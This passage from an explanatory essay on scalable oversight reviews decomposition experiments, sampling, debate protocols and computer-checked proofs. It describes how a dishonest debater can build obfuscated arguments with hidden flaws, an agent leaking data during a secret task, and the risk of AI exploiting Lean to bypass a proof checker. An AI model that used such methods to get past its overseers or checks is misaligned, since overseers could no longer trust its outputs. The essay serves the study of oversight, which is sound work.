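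The team found steadier progress when people criticized other people's work. On an easier mathematics test, accuracy rose from 66% for people's own answers to 94% at the third level. Part of that gain came from having more people work on each question. A majority vote among second-level judges, which took about the same total effort, reached 91%.

Each level gives people more to read, since they see everything from the levels below. Yet they generally took no longer at higher levels, and often took less time, which suggests that the critiques helped them decide where to look. The approach avoids having to decide where to divide an output, but people still depend on what the AI criticized.

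### Who divided the work, who judged it, and what counted as success

These experiments seem to disagree about whether decomposition works, partly because they tested different things.

| Experiment | Who or what divided the output | Who judged the parts | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4, using feedback from people's repairs | Programmers | The repaired program passed the tests |
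| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini for about 80% of subtasks, online raters for the rest | The combined answer matched the answer key |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Online raters, who often saw Gemini's answers | The group's answer matched the answer key |
| Krishna and colleagues | A fixed rule | Experienced freelancers | Judges agreed with one another |
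| Wen and colleagues (2025) | Nobody; an AI system added critiques | Graduates | The person's answer matched the answer key |

People benefited most when they could reliably check whether they had succeeded. A programmer who misunderstood one of GPT-4's functions would see the program fail its tests and could try again. The online raters had no such check, and many of them also saw a model's answer. The programmers were more skilled at their task too, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference was due to the tests.

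The two delegation experiments also differ in how accurately people answered questions that the model got wrong. In the earlier one, individual accuracy on these questions was about the same without help (19.3%) as with delegation (20.5%). The researchers attribute this to people answering subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But they write elsewhere that the interface displayed those answers, so it is unclear whether hiding them would protect people's judgment.

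For premise 3, the programming experiment is good evidence that a well-chosen division can make difficult material easier to work with, at least for people who already know the field. The deception questions show that the choice of division can make premise 4 fail, even when people could have judged the whole output. In the gardening conversation, every subtask concerned something the assistant had discussed, but none covered the only question that mattered.

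Premise 5 has had the least direct testing. No experiment that divided an output compared shallow and deep divisions of the same material, and none used anything close to a week's work. Most of the material was a single question, a short program or a page of text.

Researchers also need an answer key, so they have to choose questions with known answers. This excludes much of the work that is hardest to oversee, and even the known answers can be doubtful. Shi and colleagues found a transcript in which the agent had leaked data and raters saw model output that correctly reported the leak, but the answer key labeled the agent's behavior as not suspicious. The key seems to have recorded whether the agent's secret task succeeded, so raters who correctly noticed the leak were marked wrong.

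## Relying on parts and summaries that an AI has made

SF, the student who memorized digits as running times, could turn the times back into digits because he had made the code himself. An overseer who reads an AI system's summary can't recover what the summary left out, so they depend on premise 6, that the parts and summaries they see are faithful to the output.

### Open it, sample it or rely on a guarantee

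In this section, a part is "closed" if the overseer knows it only through a summary, a label or someone else's verdict. The overseer can open it, open a random sample of such parts, or accept it based on some guarantee.

Opening a part means going back to the original material. Doing so gives the overseer the best evidence, provided they understand it, but uses up the time the summary was supposed to save. Opening all 256 leaves in the earlier example, at five minutes each, would take about 21 hours.

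Sampling takes less effort but reliably finds only common faults. Suppose the overseer opens 25 of the 256 leaves at random. If 26 leaves are faulty, the chance of missing all of them is about 6%. If only one is faulty, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

A guarantee is a reason to think that a fault would have been found without the overseer looking for it. For example, a second AI system may have had an incentive to find faults, or a program may have checked every step. A guarantee takes little time per part, but somebody has to set it up, and the overseer has to understand what it covers and assumes. An AI system's own confidence is a weak guarantee, as GPT-5-mini's answers to the deception questions showed.

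### Opening only the disputed part

Debate is a way to find which part of an AI's output to examine in detail. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question. A person then judges which system gave the most true and useful information. If one debater makes a false claim, the other can attack it, and the argument narrows to that claim.

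*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. The reviewing system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the code defends it by tracing what the function does. The reviewer then disputes one step, where the function uses a library (a collection of ready-made code). The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The person judging only has to look up the version number, which a non-expert could do.

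In the earlier tree, the debaters would choose one of four parts at each of the four levels, and the person would judge one leaf instead of 256. This works only if the opposing debater can find the fault and the person checks the disputed point instead of taking a debater's word for it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives some evidence that both conditions matter. The study used AI judges, not people, on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge did much less of its own checking after seeing the critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. One critique gave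 nearly all the benefit, so a long exchange may not be necessary.

### When nobody can find the fault

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a serious weakness found by running debates with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often give an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that nobody can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument has so many steps, and so few bad ones, that checking steps at random will probably miss the error. The honest debater can only answer that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

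Their simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' version, the dishonest debater claims that it has none and splits this claim into statements that there is no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. Nearly all of these statements are true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but could identify it only by finding a factor. Finding one is so hard for numbers of this size that a widely used encryption method depends on the difficulty.

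Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one proves little. They were more worried about the physics questions they had been using, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, for each of these questions a debater could construct obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. Their evidence is a set of examples, and they don't report how often such arguments misled judges.

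Honest arguments were hard to tell apart from these because they were also long and could fail at any of many steps. About 30 steps covered less than half of one honest argument. The largest disagreement over any step that the judge could assess directly was whether it was almost certain or 96% likely. To side with the honest debater on such a step, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure. Miller's listeners could reliably tell apart only about six pitches. The comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to hope that people can distinguish a 96% chance from a 99% one.

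An expert may know an answer through concepts built up over years, which act as chunks and keep the argument short. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace those concepts with many simpler steps. The longer argument may be organized so differently from the expert's own thinking that even the expert couldn't find an error in it. Dividing an output until a non-expert can follow every part may therefore make its errors harder for anyone to find.

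Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust two kinds of argument. One is short enough that someone would find even a single flaw. The other is robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws, in which case checking a random sample would probably reveal one. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind, and that this problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

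### Making the other side find the fault

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. It works as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer and divides the case for it into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
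4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains points for identifying a real error in the probabilities, in the right direction, and loses points for getting the direction wrong.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can be certain that one is false and still give each a 90% chance of being true. To win points, the prover must find a probability that is badly wrong, but it will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If it hides the fault again among ten smaller claims, the error shrinks to about one point. The dishonest prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that nobody can find, whereas the honest side in an ordinary debate loses if it can't find the flaw.

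An honest estimator can provably beat a dishonest prover on average without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover can also provably win, but only under certain assumptions.

One is stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend too heavily on small errors in the subclaims. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

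where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to threaten this claim, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

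An honest prover can count on a score of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of division. With four levels, that is 1/1,024 if ρ is 4, and one in ten billion if ρ is 100. The method therefore can't usefully reward delicate arguments, even true ones, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This could seriously limit its use in oversight, since a data analysis is often sound only if every step is. A prover can sometimes avoid the problem by supplying overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the same program, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one piece.

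The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the person's final judgment must be right. These are mathematical results, and the researchers haven't tried the method with human judges. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error because of the way it defined stability. Three of the coauthors later found and fixed the error.

### People who changed their minds

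More ordinary debates have helped people correct themselves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported experiments with 507 people recruited online, on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

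For comparison, some participants instead questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the two statements, whether or not it was true. The table shows how often people were right before and after.

| What people saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
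| A debate, with a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the improvements in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. The percentages in the second row match 38 and 53 right answers from 92 people. People who read a debate ended up only moderately better than the 50% that guessing would give, and about two in five were still wrong. With groups of this size, the nine-point gap between the final scores in the first two rows could also be due to chance.

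Even so, the direction of the result is encouraging, because raters in Shi and colleagues' experiment corrected fewer of a model's mistakes when they had its help. Those raters saw one model's view, whereas people who read a debate saw an argument against every false statement. People's confidence after a debate was also informative. Answers given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of all answers. Discussing the question with other participants after the debate did not improve accuracy.

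The debates in the experiment were short arguments about a single fact, so they didn't test whether debate helps people open the right part of a large output. AI judges also gained less consistently than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. That drop matters for any plan to save human effort by having weaker AI systems judge the debates.

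### Finding the crux of a disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (July 2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tried having the two AI systems cooperate. The systems look for the crux, which is the premise, step or subquestion that their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either system may switch to the other's answer.

The researchers took difficult multiple-choice questions from three expert-level tests and kept 620 on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. A weaker model then judged each case. The table gives its average accuracy and the accuracy of always following whichever of the two models was right more often.

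| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Looking for the crux together | 62.1% |
| Always following the better model | 64.6% |

Looking for the crux worked much better than debate, but the judge contributed very little. The two models ended in agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the judges accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. These included cases where both models had settled on the wrong answer, which the researchers call agreement traps. The researchers also assumed that the models were trying to be honest.

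No people judged these cases, and the models left only about a dozen disagreements unresolved, so the experiment gives almost no evidence about whether a non-expert can judge a crux that the models have found. An overseer who accepts whatever two AI systems agree on is relying on a closed part, and needs some other reason to think the systems wouldn't make the same mistake.

### Proofs that a computer checks

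The strongest guarantee for a closed part is a computer-checked formal proof, such as the one for the four-color theorem. People or AI systems can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. Once a proof passes, a reader who trusts the checker only has to check the statement and the definitions it uses.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, far more than anyone could read carefully, but a school student can understand what it proves.

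Reading the classification of finite simple groups takes more work. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same as before. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists every finite one. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version that is 43.1 million lines long.

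Writing out every step exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published work. The most serious was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the new proof avoids this problem by using a different argument. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the flawed argument had been in print since 1986.

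The classification of finite simple groups states that every finite simple group belongs to one of the listed families or is one of 26 exceptions. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, had already written a version of this statement in a few lines of Lean, without the proof. But the definitions of the families and exceptions are substantial. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructed eight of the families and 15 of the exceptions as a separate project.

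A mistake in a definition can make a theorem worthless while leaving its proof valid. If the definition of "simple" were so strict that no group could meet it, the classification of finite simple groups would be true but would apply to no group. *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (Testa, 2026) warns that definitions and statements written by AI are more likely than human ones to miss their intended meaning, though people tend to notice this quickly. It also warns that AI systems might exploit features of Lean to bypass the checker. Someone therefore has to confirm that the checker really ran on the finished proof.

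Another team working on the classification found that two classic texts had conflicting definitions. The team's system stops at doubtful cases and passes them to people, as 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

### What the software proofs cover

Proofs can also replace sampling in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz tests programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether they crash. Fuzz testing can check only a sample of possible inputs, whereas the proofs cover every input up to a certain size.

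The project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements, so people didn't have to write a new statement for each library, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, where a fuzz test passes data to a library, and inputs under 64 MB. They assume a mathematical model of one kind of processor and of Linux. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check.

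That doesn't mean the libraries work correctly. A program for unpacking compressed files could return the wrong file every time without ever crashing. A proof can also cover correctness if a published standard defines the right result. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that Linux's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's standard.

### Whether the statement is the right one

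A checker can't decide whether a statement expresses what people wanted. The owner of the online shop described earlier might ask for a proof that no combination of discounts brings a price below zero. The owner could understand that statement without reading any code, and trying to prove it would reveal the case in which the shop owes a student $5. But a program that set every price to zero would satisfy it too. The owner would need further statements about what each customer should pay, and could easily forget one.

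In the fly laboratory, only someone who already knew how to do the analysis could have specified the right way to average. A proof about the program would also have to assume that the speeds in the data file were accurate, just as the proofs about libraries assume that their model of the processor is right.

Most of what people ask AI systems for, such as a fair summary, a worthwhile experiment or good medical advice, has no definition precise enough for a computer to check. The same is true of whether an assistant is trying to mislead its user. Even in programming, people often discover a requirement only when something violates it, as when the AI-written fix disrupted the way people normally viewed their mail. Smaller claims within such outputs can still be exact. For example, a computer can confirm that every quotation in a report appears in its source, but a person has to judge whether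 the report represents the source fairly.
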